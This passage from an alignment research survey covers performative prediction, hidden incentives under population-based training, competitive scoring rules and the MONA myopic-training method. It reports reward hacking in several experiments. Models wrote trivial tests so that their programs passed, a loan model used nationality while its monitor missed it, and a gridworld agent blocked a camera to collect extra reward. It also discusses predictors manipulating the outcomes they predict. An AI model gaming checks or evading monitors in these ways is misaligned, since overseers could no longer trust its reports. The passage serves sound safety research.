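where ε limits how far the data can move when the parameters change by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the squared error in the video example, γ and β are equal and ε is 0.5, so the distance halves every round.

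Retraining may not converge if any of the theorem's conditions is violated. If each predicted minute added 1.5 minutes of watching, the predictions would rise from 2 to 5, then to 9.5 and 16.25, and keep growing.

Sudden jumps in how people respond to predictions can also keep a model from settling. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A prediction of 90% brings extra care, so the risk in the new data is 20%. The next model predicts 20%, the extra care stops, and the risk returns to 90%, so no prediction is stable. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), such jumps are common because people often act when a prediction crosses a threshold.

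### Strong feedback

Hardt's main result is that retraining can settle even when a model's influence is very strong, if developers add a penalty for large predictions. In the runaway example, a penalty equal to the square of the prediction halves each new estimate. The predictions then settle at 4 minutes, which is too low because people watch for 8. But if feedback is equally strong for every video, the settled predictions are proportional to what people would watch without promotion, so the ranking is right. Hardt says that if clicks depend 90% on the platform's ranking and 10% on quality, repeated optimization will eventually settle on quality.

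Equal feedback is a strong assumption. Suppose a second video would hold people for only 1.5 minutes without promotion, but its audience is easier to influence, so each predicted minute adds 0.7 minutes of viewing. Without a penalty, its prediction settles at 1.5/(1 − 0.7) = 5, compared with 4 for the first video. Retraining eventually ranks the second video higher because its viewers are easier to influence. Hardt's more general formula allows for this case, which considerably weakens the reassuring conclusion.

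Language models can also learn from data that earlier models produced. Suppose that in every round 10% of the training text is fresh human writing and the latest language model generated the rest. In Hardt's idealized model, the gap between the language model and human writing shrinks by 10% per round, so about a tenth of it remains after 22 rounds. If developers also keep all the old generated text, each halving of the gap takes about a thousand times as many rounds as had gone before. With no fresh text, the gap in the idealized model doesn't change, but Hardt cites earlier studies in which real language models deteriorated.

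### Drifting to a self-fulfilling prediction or searching for one

Some situations have several self-fulfilling predictions. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts the probability of a run on a bank. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the AI predicts probability p, the true probability becomes:

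p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

If the newspaper predicts 10%, 60% or 90%, the true probability matches the prediction. If it starts with 50%, the true probability is 47.6%, and repeated retraining lowers the prediction to 10%. If it starts with 70%, the true probability is 71.8%, and retraining raises the prediction to 90%. The first guess therefore determines whether the bank will probably survive.

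Abram Demski explored this problem in a short story about a machine called the Predict-O-Matic. An intern worries that the machine will have to choose among several self-fulfilling predictions. A mathematician answers that learning only moves each prediction closer to past observations, and that the machine might drift to a self-fulfilling prediction but might also cycle or wander forever. Demski later wrote that he was very uncertain about all of this and did not confidently endorse any character's view.

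Vanessa Kosoy gave a simple model of drift in a comment on *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (John_Maxwell, 2019). In the model, a machine's prediction of A comes true 99% of the time, and its prediction of B always comes true. The machine assumes that its predictions have no influence and predicts each outcome about as often as it has occurred. If it predicts A half the time, A occurs 49.5% of the time, so it starts to predict A slightly less often, which makes A rarer still. If it retrained fully each round, A's share would fall below 1% after about 390 rounds. The one-point difference in how often the two predictions come true decides the long-run outcome, although the machine never compares them.

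People can contribute to the drift. In the same discussion, Demski described someone who often does whatever the machine predicts they will do. Their behaviour becomes more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. Together, the person and the machine arrive at a self-fulfilling prediction, even though the learning algorithm isn't searching for one. John_Maxwell's follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*, adds a case in which operators keep asking the same question and each new answer accounts for how people will react to the last one. A machine that predicted this whole exchange could give the final answer immediately.

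An AI that searches for the best score may reach a very different result from one that drifts through retraining. In the bank example, a stable prediction of 10% or 90% has an expected squared error of 0.09. If the AI predicts a run with certainty, a run becomes 94.6% likely and the expected error falls to 0.054. Because no other prediction scores better, a searching AI would choose this one, even though retraining from 50% would have led to calm. In Hudson's hospital, the best-scoring prediction is 70%, because it is the highest that does not trigger extra care and therefore the closest to the 90% risk of death that results.

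The commenters disagreed about whether ordinary training would produce such a machine. John_Maxwell expected a predictor to treat information about itself like any other data. Lukas Finnveden agreed for training on a fixed set of past events, where predictions cannot affect the answers. But he argued that if the machine predicts real future events and training keeps whatever scores well, training will favour models that find self-fulfilling predictions. John_Maxwell replied that gradient descent does not simulate the future to account for this feedback. Both can be right, because a gradient step treats the data already collected as fixed, while a process that compares whole learners by their later results does not.

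### A game against one's past self

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested the effect of adding such a process to short-sighted learners. Auto-induced distributional shift is their name for a change that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs. This change can be desirable, as when a collision warning prevents the crashes it predicts. But a news recommender can become more accurate either by predicting its readers better or by making them more predictable, and its accuracy score does not show which it did.

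Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden from a learner if it does not learn to act on the incentive, even though doing so would improve its performance. To check whether an incentive stays hidden, they used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each learner plays against its own previous move. The table shows the learner's reward in the current round.

| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
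|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting raises the learner's current reward by 1/2, whatever it did last time, but lowers its next reward by 1. Always defecting therefore yields −1/2 per round, while always cooperating yields 0. Cooperating is better for any discount factor above 0.5, but Krueger and colleagues set it to 0, so the learners should have defected.

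Each learner had one adjustable number that set its probability of defecting. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted this number using only the current reward. Learners trained this way almost always defected, as intended.

The researchers then added population-based training, an outer loop that trains many learners in parallel. After a fixed number of rounds, called the interval, it does the following:

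1. It ranks the learners by their reward in the last round of the interval.
2. It replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, including their parameters.
3. It makes random changes to the settings that control learning, in this case the learning rate.

The reward at each step and the discount factor stayed the same, but many learners now cooperated most of the time. A learner that has been cooperating gets 0 in the last round, while one that has been defecting gets −1/2, so the outer loop tends to copy the cooperator. Between copying steps, ordinary training pushes every learner back towards defection. The result depends on whether copying or training has the stronger effect, much as in selection among lineages of bacteria.

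Krueger and colleagues tried populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. Larger populations cooperated more, because they were more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy. Shorter intervals also increased cooperation, because they let the outer loop intervene more often. Cooperation became common only when the population was large enough and the interval short enough.

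Some learners cooperated even when the interval was a single round, which meant the outer loop used only one reward from each learner. Krueger and colleagues explain this with a population of five cooperators, one of which starts to defect. It gets 1/2 while the others get 0, so the outer loop copies it over another learner. In the next round the copy gets 1/2, because its environment still reflects the previous learner's cooperation. The original defector gets −1/2, so the outer loop replaces it with the copy, which is also a defector. Both then get −1/2 and become the next candidates for replacement by a cooperator, so defection does not take over, though it keeps appearing.

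To separate this effect from selection over longer periods, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used gradients to maximize the total reward over the interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one round. An outer loop can therefore produce far-sighted behaviour by adding up rewards over time or by favouring learners whose past behaviour has left them in a good position.

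A second test used ordinary prediction instead of a game. The learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best short-sighted prediction was zero for both. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other would not vary randomly in the next round, making it easier to predict. A prediction just above 0.5 added about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round but reduced the error later. Plain learners kept predicting about zero, while learners in large populations under the outer loop often predicted above 0.5.

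### Cooperation without an outer loop

Krueger and colleagues also found cooperation without an outer loop when they tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually picks the one with the higher estimate. They again used a discount factor of 0, so each estimate was the average reward the learner had received when it took that action. The learner picked an action at random in 10% of rounds. In three of the first five runs, it cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time.

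The learner's habit of repeating its last action had distorted its average rewards. If cooperation and defection were equally common in the previous round, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −1/2, so the learner would defect. But a learner that usually repeats itself mostly receives the rewards for defecting after defecting (−1/2) and cooperating after cooperating (0). It attributes these rewards to its current action, although they depend partly on the previous one.

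The learner's estimates for cooperating and defecting can stay close together. During a long run of cooperation, an occasional random defection gets a reward of 1/2, which raises the estimate for defecting. Once that estimate is the higher one, the learner defects repeatedly and gets −1/2 each time, so the estimate soon falls again. In the runs where this happened, both estimates stayed near −0.07, and the learner never discovered that cooperating leads to higher rewards later.

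The result is fragile. Only 10 of the 30 runs led mostly to cooperation, and the others led to constant defection. Even those 10 depended on a special setup, in which the researchers gave the learner one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and started the game as if it had just cooperated. Without such a start, it always learned to defect. Still, cooperation lasted for 50,000 rounds in some runs, so setting the discount factor to 0 does not guarantee short-sighted behaviour.

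### Recommending news

Krueger and colleagues next simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. In each step, a user arrives, a small neural network trained only to predict clicks chooses an article for the top position, and the user clicks on something. The user's type then becomes more likely to return if it is interested in the top article, and its interest in that kind of article grows.

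The outer loop had 20 learners and copied the most accurate ones every 10 steps. The researchers ran 20 trials with it and 20 without, using matching random seeds. With the outer loop, accuracy improved faster, but the mix of users and their interests also changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, one type of user typically made up nearly the whole audience.

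A faster learner might change its users more simply because it becomes accurate sooner, so the researchers also compared learners at the same accuracy. At low accuracy, users shifted less with the outer loop than with plain training. They shifted more only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that a learner has to be fairly accurate before selection can favour learners that change their users.

The simulation was built so that any recommender would change its users. It therefore shows that an outer loop can increase the change, but it does not measure how much real recommenders change people. The pattern depended on starting with a roughly even mix of users, and on users coming and going faster than their interests changed.

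### Rotating learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping as a remedy. It moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. If there are more learners than steps between the outer loop's comparisons, no learner returns to the same copy before the next comparison. A learner that cooperates then gives up 1/2 immediately, and the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. Cooperating therefore makes a learner look worse than its rivals, so the outer loop stops favouring cooperation.

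Rotation worked well in both small tests, returning behaviour almost to the level of plain training. The main exception was a population of 10 with an interval of one round, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotation also prevented Q-learning from settling on cooperation, because a learner's current reward no longer depended on its own previous action.

In the news simulation, however, rotation had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed under the outer loop. Slow rotation does not explain this, because there were 20 learners and only 10 steps in an interval. Krueger and colleagues point out that the copies of the environment began with the same users but became different over time, so the best recommendations in one copy might be wrong in another. In the game, every copy keeps the same rules and a move affects only the next round, whereas in the news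 simulation changes to users build up over hundreds of steps. Without the outer loop, rotation mainly made learning worse.

The failure is a serious limitation because real groups of users differ and remember what they have seen. Rotation also does not remove changes that the recommender causes without having been selected for causing them. At best, it removes the advantage a learner gains over the others by causing such changes.

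### Scoring predictors that influence outcomes

An outer loop is one of four routes that Hudson lists by which a predictor could come to exploit its influence. The others are:

- The model searches for the prediction with the best expected score, either by design or because it learned to.
- The model learns from historical data, where it had no influence, and generalizes badly to situations where it does.
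- Developers create powerful models by some process other than gradient-based updates.

Hudson's second route, which includes population-based training, covers any selection pressure other than gradient descent, such as economic competition between AI companies.

One response is to change how predictors are scored. A proper scoring rule gives a predictor the best expected score for reporting their true beliefs, provided the report does not affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues showed that when predictions do affect outcomes, every strictly proper rule has cases where only one prediction is self-fulfilling but a different prediction scores better.

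In a coin example from Perdomo and colleagues, the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. The only accurate prediction is 75%. But a prediction of about 83% has a lower expected squared error, although the true chance is then only about 77%, because the exaggeration makes the coin more predictable and this outweighs the inaccuracy. In simulations by Oesterheld and colleagues, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common among the best-scoring predictions.

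For questions with two possible answers, a suitable scoring rule can make the errors as small as one likes, but the rule soon becomes impractical as the errors shrink. Suppose that changing a prediction changes the true probability by half as much. With the rule that Oesterheld and colleagues construct, keeping errors to around one percentage point would make accuracy about 360 times as important for predictions near 67% as for predictions near 50%. With three or more possible answers, no proper scoring rule can make the errors arbitrarily small in general.

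Oesterheld and colleagues therefore also considered training that holds the outcome fixed while it adjusts the prediction, as retraining does. If this training converges, the final prediction is accurate, and the method does not favour one self-fulfilling prediction over another. This is an advantage of myopic training, but it does not ensure a good outcome, since the newspaper's AI could still drift to predicting a 90% chance of a bank run.

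Another approach is to have the predictor make a separate prediction for each action a decision-maker might take. The choice of action then no longer affects whether a given prediction is accurate, but the predictor can still influence the choice. Suppose treatment A succeeds 50% of the time and treatment B 25%. If the predictor reports both honestly, the decision-maker chooses A, whose outcome is as hard to predict as a fair coin flip. If it claims that A succeeds only 20% of the time, the decision-maker chooses B, and the predictor gets a better score for its honest prediction about B.

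Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and score each by how much more accurate it is than the others. The decision-maker considers the most favourable prediction for each action. If one predictor understates the benefits of treatment A, an honest rival still reports 50%, so the decision-maker still chooses A. If one exaggerates the benefits of B, the decision-maker may choose B, but that predictor then scores worse than its honest rival. Making the outcome easier to predict brings no advantage because it helps both equally. Rotation similarly gives rivals the benefit of a learner's influence.

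Hudson proved that every equilibrium leads to the best action when all the predictors know the true probabilities. He also proved that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only those that use this kind of competition can provide the right incentives. Developers are therefore unlikely to get such honest predictions by accident.

Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training could directly exploit a prediction's effect on the decision. With ordinary scoring, predictions became more accurate for the chosen action but less accurate across all actions combined, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. With competitive scoring, both kinds of accuracy kept rising and the decisions were better. Competitive scoring also removed manipulation that a model had already learned, and one version did so faster than training in which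 the model could not influence the decision. The results are encouraging, but Hudson has not yet shown that the method works outside a toy environment or proved that it works when predictors have different information.

### Applying the three tests

Suppose the payoff test cuts the benefit of having cooperated in the previous round from 1 to 0.25. Always cooperating then earns −0.75 per round, while always defecting still earns −0.5. A plain learner with a discount factor of 0 defects in both versions, so it fails the test. Under the outer loop, learners that cooperated in the original game would lose to defectors, so the whole process passes. The Q-learner would also stop cooperating, because its averages mix the effects of its previous and current moves. It therefore passes without foresight or an outer loop, which makes the payoff test less reliable when a learner's actions are correlated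 over time.

Plain retraining also fails the payoff test. If the video platform could earn far more next year by making people watch longer, retraining would still fit the same data in the same way. But it does well on the disturbance test, because if someone changes the prediction from 4 to 10, retraining brings it back to 4. The bank's prediction recovers from a narrower range of changes. If someone raises it from 10% to 50%, it returns to 10%, but if they raise it to 70%, it goes to 90%. With the outer loop, a population of cooperators can also recover by replacing a few defectors. If every learner defects, the outer loop has no cooperator to copy until one appears by chance.

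If the video platform stopped using predictions to decide where to display videos, they would no longer influence its data, and the prediction would settle at 2 instead of 4. In the game, most of the cooperation disappears if one removes the outer loop or uses rotation to break the link between a learner's move and its own next reward, so the far-sighted behaviour required both the loop and the link. In the news simulation, plain training is enough to change users without the outer loop, but they change more slowly.

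## Training one step at a time with a far-sighted overseer

An outer loop can give short-sighted learners foresight that their rewards do not encourage. Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method presented by Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2025, is meant to control where foresight comes from. An overseer scores each action by how useful it seems for the future, and training rewards the agent only for the current step. The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only if each step looks good to the overseer.

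### Reward hacking over several steps

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way that the designer would not want. A chatbot can do it in one reply by telling users what they want to hear. Multi-step reward hacking requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, an agent might first weaken a test and then pass it.

Hacks that take several steps are harder to catch, because early steps can interfere with how the overseer judges later ones. They can also lead to situations no human has seen. When the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol, one of its moves looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go determine who won, so a baffling plan that wins is a good plan. But when the reward might be wrong, the overseer may be unable to tell whether a baffling plan that scores well is brilliant or a hack.

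MONA gives up plans that baffle the overseer, whether they are hacks or good strategies. The overseer does not have to recognize a hack, only to withhold approval from steps that have no visible use.

### The objectives side by side

In the table, rᵢ is the immediate reward at step i and Aᵢ is the overseer's approval of the action at that step. Where chance affects the result, the agent maximizes the average.

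| Training method | What the action at step i should maximize |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + … until the episode ends |
| MONA | rᵢ + Aᵢ |
| MONA with a horizon of M steps | rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + … + γᴹ⁻¹rᵢ₊ₘ₋₁, plus the approval at the end of those M steps |

In the earlier task, an agent at A can go left for 1 or right towards the 10 at B. An overseer who foresees the 10 gives going right an approval of 9, so a MONA agent goes right. But if the 10 comes from a flaw in the scoring that the overseer does not know about, going right looks pointless to the overseer and gets an approval of 0, so the MONA agent goes left. Ordinary reinforcement learning leads the agent to B in both cases. The MONA agent would also miss the 10 if it were a real benefit that the overseer had failed to foresee.

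A MONA agent's performance depends on the overseer's approval. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true value of the next situation under the best policy, MONA finds the best policy. If it equals the value under an expert's policy, the agent performs one round of policy iteration, so it does at least as well as the expert, whereas a perfect imitator would only match the expert.

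### Which future states the agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues state the safety argument as a theorem about causal influence diagrams, which have arrows from each decision to the things it affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its decision, through that thing, to a reward in its objective.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the current state, which affects the next state, and so on. The agent is trained on all the rewards that follow, so it has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Under MONA, each action is trained only on the immediate reward and the overseer's approval, so the agent has an incentive to control only those two things and the state its action directly affects.

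Under the theorem, the agent therefore has no reason to prepare a situation in which later rewards will be easier to get, but it still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current action. The theorem assumes that later states do not affect the current approval, so it does not apply to an overseer who waits to see how things turn out.

### Writing tests and then passing them

For the main experiment with language models, the researchers trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on short programming problems. In each two-step episode, the model wrote ten tests, each with an input and the expected output, and then wrote a program to pass them. A fixed language model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program was the share of the model's own tests that it passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini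 was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

Both training methods used the same rewards. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for the program also reinforced the tests that came before it, while MONA reinforced each step only with its own reward.

Suppose thorough and trivial tests both earn 0.1 for correctness, and the program then earns 0.6 on the thorough tests and 1 on the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the trivial tests because they lead to a total of 1.1, compared with 0.7 for the thorough ones. MONA counts only the 0.1 for correctness when it scores the tests, so it favours neither.

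After about 500 training steps, the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the list unchanged. Later in training, it repeated one test and wrote a program that returned a constant. The MONA model's program called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, the models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning earned more reward in training but did much worse on held-out, high-quality tests.

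The MONA models also tried trivial tests during training, so they had come across the hack but did not adopt it. The rewards did not favour varied tests, so the variety in MONA's tests probably came from Gemini's earlier training. A model less inclined to write varied tests might have needed approval that also took coverage into account.

In a second experiment, a language model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning used applicants' nationality in loan decisions without the monitor noticing, while a MONA model did not. In a third, inconclusive experiment, the team expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two bidders to take turns winning auctions cheaply. The bidders tried this but went back to competing, as they did under MONA. The team suspects a problem with the learning setup.

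### How a longer horizon brings the hack back

The language-model episodes had only two steps, so Farquhar and colleagues used a small gridworld to study longer plans. An agent on a four-by-four grid can push two boxes towards a hole in the corner. The reward is 1 for each box that goes in, minus 0.01 for each move. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box falling in, so the agent should be rewarded for only one box. However, the agent can block the camera's view with a box and then push both boxes into the hole. If the intended route takes 6 moves and this hack takes 20, the returns are 0.94 and 1.80.

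The researchers calculated approval from a policy that pushes in one box and stops. They varied the horizon M from one step to the full 50-step episode. With a one-step horizon, the agent did not learn to block the camera. As the horizon grew, it blocked the camera from more and more starting positions. Moves that set up the hack carry a small immediate penalty, and their benefit counts only if the horizon is long enough to include the extra reward.

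When the researchers added random noise to the approval, the agent had to look further ahead to do the task well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave good performance without hacking. In another version, the researchers varied the number of boxes needed to block the camera from one to three. The more boxes it took, the longer the horizon could be before the hack appeared. Developers of a real system would not know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess conservatively.

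The M-step version is also harder to predict than plain MONA. Later rewards can affect how the agent will act within the next M steps, and so indirectly affect the present step. A longer horizon also doesn't always increase the total reward. In one of the team's examples, an agent that looks one step ahead collects 91 and one that looks two steps ahead collects −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one route and −1, 10 and −100 on the other would produce this result.

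The team repeated the comparison with neural networks and the algorithm PPO. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports the final rates from the data they released:

| Training method | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA | 0.0% | 99.9% |

Farquhar and colleagues also started MONA training from a network that always blocked the camera. The network unlearned the hack and learned the intended behaviour in about as many steps as a new network needed. So besides keeping agents from discovering hacks, MONA stops reinforcing hacks they already know.

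### When approval depends on real outcomes

Multi-step hacking can return if the overseer tries to improve approval by letting the agent's action play out and seeing whether it helped, even though the agent still optimizes only one step.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in the loan task. They had a frozen model, which training never changed, finish the task after the agent's first step, and used its score to calculate the approval for that step. The agent still made its own loan decisions, but their results did not count towards the reward for its first step, so it could not increase that reward by cooperating with its future self. But nationality began to affect the loan decisions again. The agent had learned to take first steps that led the frozen model to the decisions with the highest scores.

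The failure follows from the theorem, because an arrow now leads from the agent's action to the frozen model's decision, and from there to the approval. The objective still has only two terms, but one of them contains the result of later steps. Using a frozen model removes the agent's incentive to cooperate with itself but gives it an incentive to influence the frozen model.

Repeating the procedure could make matters worse. Choosing the action after which a frozen policy scores best amounts to one round of policy iteration. If developers repeatedly replaced the frozen model with a copy of the improved agent and trained again, foresight would spread backwards one step per round, as it did through the three rooms next to A. In a finite task with exact scores, the process would end with the best policy for the flawed reward, which is what ordinary reinforcement learning aims for, even though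 every round of training was myopic.

Giving feedback on every step does not by itself prevent long-range optimization. *AgentPRM* (2025), a method for training language-model agents, scores each step by the probability that the agent will eventually succeed if it continues with its current policy. These scores are useful when developers trust their measure of success, but MONA excludes them because they also give credit to steps that lead to success by hacking.

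### From prediction to full reinforcement learning

The methods of producing approval form a range, which Farquhar and colleagues order roughly from safest to least safe.

| How the overseer decides on approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task | Rejects good plans that the overseer could not carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues, without seeing what it does | Misses plans whose benefits the overseer cannot foresee |
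| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a high reward without mentioning that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task personally, in a simulation or in reality, and uses the result | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulation | Has nearly the same incentives as ordinary reinforcement learning, except where the simulation differs from reality |
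| Lets the agent finish the task in reality and calculates the usual return | Is ordinary reinforcement learning |

The team expects that predicting an action's usefulness, without watching what follows, will often be the best choice. They describe the approval in their main experiments the same way. The danger of the prediction market is less obvious because nobody in it has to observe the real outcome. If traders correctly predict that a hack will succeed, their predictions can bring the hack's reward into the approval, just as observation would.

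In a discussion of the method, Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, recommended letting the overseer of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action. If the agent clicks on a restaurant's menu when it should be booking a table, the overseer can see the mistake and approve of going back. Shah thought this would prevent many simple errors without much risk. The risk grows when the overseer can see results from further ahead, because more of the agent's possible hacks then have time to work.

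### Approval-directed agents

MONA draws on Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly an overseer would rate each action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. It does not look for the action with the best consequences, although the overseer may consider consequences when rating an action.

Christiano expected this kind of agent to fail more gracefully than one with a goal. If the overseer barely looks at the options, the agent becomes careless too, and someone will probably notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal might hide the problem to keep pursuing that goal. He also hoped developers could start with a weak agent and a human overseer, then improve both together.

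The ratings have to reflect how much is at stake. Suppose an agent thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and a detour only 0.01, so the agent crosses. If the overseer instead rates a safe crossing 1, a detour 0.999 and a collapse 0, crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99 but the detour has 0.999, so the agent takes the detour. Like a value function, approval has to reflect how much better or worse each result is, because choices under uncertainty depend on those differences.

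In Christiano's proposal, the agent chooses actions by predicting how much approval they would get. MONA only trains the agent on approval, so it offers less assurance about how the agent will reason.

### Ngo's objections and Shah's replies

In 2020 Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued that myopic training has major drawbacks and no clear safety benefit. His exchange with Shah predates the MONA experiments and covers the main reasons to doubt the method.

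Ngo objects that myopic training is harder because the overseer has to predict the results of each action. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer can wait for the reply and then reward or punish the agent. In myopic training, the overseer must judge the email before anyone has replied. Training AlphaGo this way would have required someone to understand the merits of each move, which Ngo thought would have delayed the program by years or decades.

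Shah replied that somebody has to predict the long-term effects anyway, since developers cannot wait a hundred years to reward one action. He preferred that the overseer do this, because an agent might not choose the effects that people consider good. He also argued that the overseer could be more capable than the agent. For example, a slow overseer with help from other AI systems could train a fast agent.

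Ngo also doubted that myopic training would prevent manipulation. He imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda that favours AI. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict how the novel will continue. If the prediction is detailed enough, it will contain the propaganda, which influences the overseer to give the first paragraph a higher score. Training then reinforces the whole manipulative plan, although the overseer scored only one paragraph.

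A less detailed prediction might protect the overseer, but Ngo thought it would also make the agent less useful. An overseer who trains an agent to build a rocket has to foresee, months before the launch, why the rocket will need a particular bolt. Ngo doubted that anyone could predict well enough to approve the right bolts without also predicting well enough to reproduce the propaganda.

Shah's main defence was that errors in approval are less dangerous than errors in reward. A small mistake in a reward can make a catastrophic plan score highest, because almost any long-term goal is easier to reach with more power. This is unlikely to happen with a small mistake in approval unless the overseer approves of the steps that lead to catastrophe. He gave the example of an AI that was supposed to win a boat race but learned to go round in circles collecting points. A person overseeing each action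 would not have approved of the circling.

Ngo answered that useful approval brings back the same incentives. If an overseer approves of whatever leads to more berries, and gaining power leads to more berries, the agent learns to gain power. Shah expected the overseer to disapprove once the agent tried to take over the world to get berries. Ngo replied that an equally attentive overseer could give this a low reward in ordinary training too. Much of their disagreement was about whether people can judge actions without estimating how good the consequences will be. Shah thought people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when they face something new.

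They agreed that myopic training does not guarantee myopic cognition. An agent may need to plan many steps ahead to work out which action a far-sighted overseer will approve of. Ngo pointed out that one can convert any approval into a reward that favours the same behaviour. Shah agreed but saw no reason to make the conversion, because the agent would then have to work out again which actions deserve credit.

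The MONA experiments support part of each position. In the test-writing task, both methods received the same feedback, and keeping the second reward from the first step was enough to prevent the hack. This is good evidence that myopic training can improve safety without a more attentive overseer. But the loan experiment with the frozen model supports Ngo's warning, because approval that tracked real outcomes more closely also rewarded manipulation. The experiments do not test his argument about rockets. To test it, an overseer would have to train an agent on a long, difficult task by prediction alone, and that agent would have to compete with one that learned from results.

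### Lower rewards and single-step hacks

MONA will almost always earn less measured reward than ordinary reinforcement learning, because it does not maximize the total. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's surprising move would be difficult or impossible to learn with MONA. They proposed the method for AI systems much more capable than those of the time, because developers may not usually be able to find and correct such systems' hacks. They did not recommend it for the systems of the time, because developers usually could.

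Developers might find it hard to tell when they have reached that point. A team member gave the example of a coding agent that leaves out error checks to make its programs faster. When the programs later fail, developers may blame the difficulty of the work. If they also trained an agent with MONA and its code caused fewer failures, they could see the benefit without having identified the hack. But this would work better if somebody had already learned how to give good approval for such tasks.

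MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into a single step. In the test-writing task, a model could write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues saw this happen in some cases, but the penalty for long programs outweighed the reward the model gained from it. They think single-step hacks are usually easier to detect and less harmful, provided that developers keep the steps small. Nobody knows how short a step must be to be safe for a very capable agent, but it might have to be extremely short.

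Training one step at a time does not guarantee safe behaviour. A sequence of actions could be a hack even if each action looks best to the overseer. An agent might also have unintended goals and take a single action that commits its later selves to them. MONA does not reward such behaviour, but the agent could still acquire it as a side effect of becoming capable in other ways.

### Replacing the perfect overseer

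The gridworld experiments mostly used approval calculated from a policy that already solved the task. Heath replaced this with learned approval. Two simple models estimated how likely an action was to belong to intended behaviour and how likely it was to belong to a hack. The approval was the difference between these estimates.

In the best run, the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath urges caution because this run had 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments had about a million, and because most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails also has little opportunity to hack, so the result could mean that MONA kept the agent safe, or that the approval was too weak to teach it much.

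The learned approval also needs examples that someone has labelled as hacks. MONA is attractive mainly because it should work even when nobody can recognize the hack, so a stronger test would train the overseer without those labels. Heath's study covers only the gridworld.

### Applying the three tests

For the payoff test, suppose the second box in the gridworld earns 10 instead of 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning then gives the agent a stronger incentive to block the camera. A MONA agent's decision about blocking the camera stays the same, even after retraining, because neither the immediate reward nor the approval for that move has changed. If the overseer learned about the larger reward and began to approve of blocking the camera, retraining would change the agent's behaviour. The agent and overseer together therefore respond to distant payoffs the overseer knows about and values. If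 approval is based on outcomes, they also respond to payoffs the overseer has never noticed.

The disturbance test has a mixed result. If someone moves the agent to another square, the approval there still favours actions that lead to the intended result, as a value function would. MONA training also recovered when it began with a network that always hacked. The method removes the incentive to create an opportunity to hack, but the agent can still take one that it finds. If someone else blocks the camera and the second box ends up one push from the hole, that push earns an immediate reward of 1, so a MONA agent may well make it.

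The removal test here is to take away the overseer's approval. When Farquhar and colleagues did this in the gridworld, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, so the one-step agent's foresight had come from the overseer. In the test-writing task, MONA removes the effect of the program's reward on the earlier tests, which ordinary training includes. The model still learned to write good programs, but it no longer learned to make the tests trivial.

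## A short-sighted imitator of a far-sighted process

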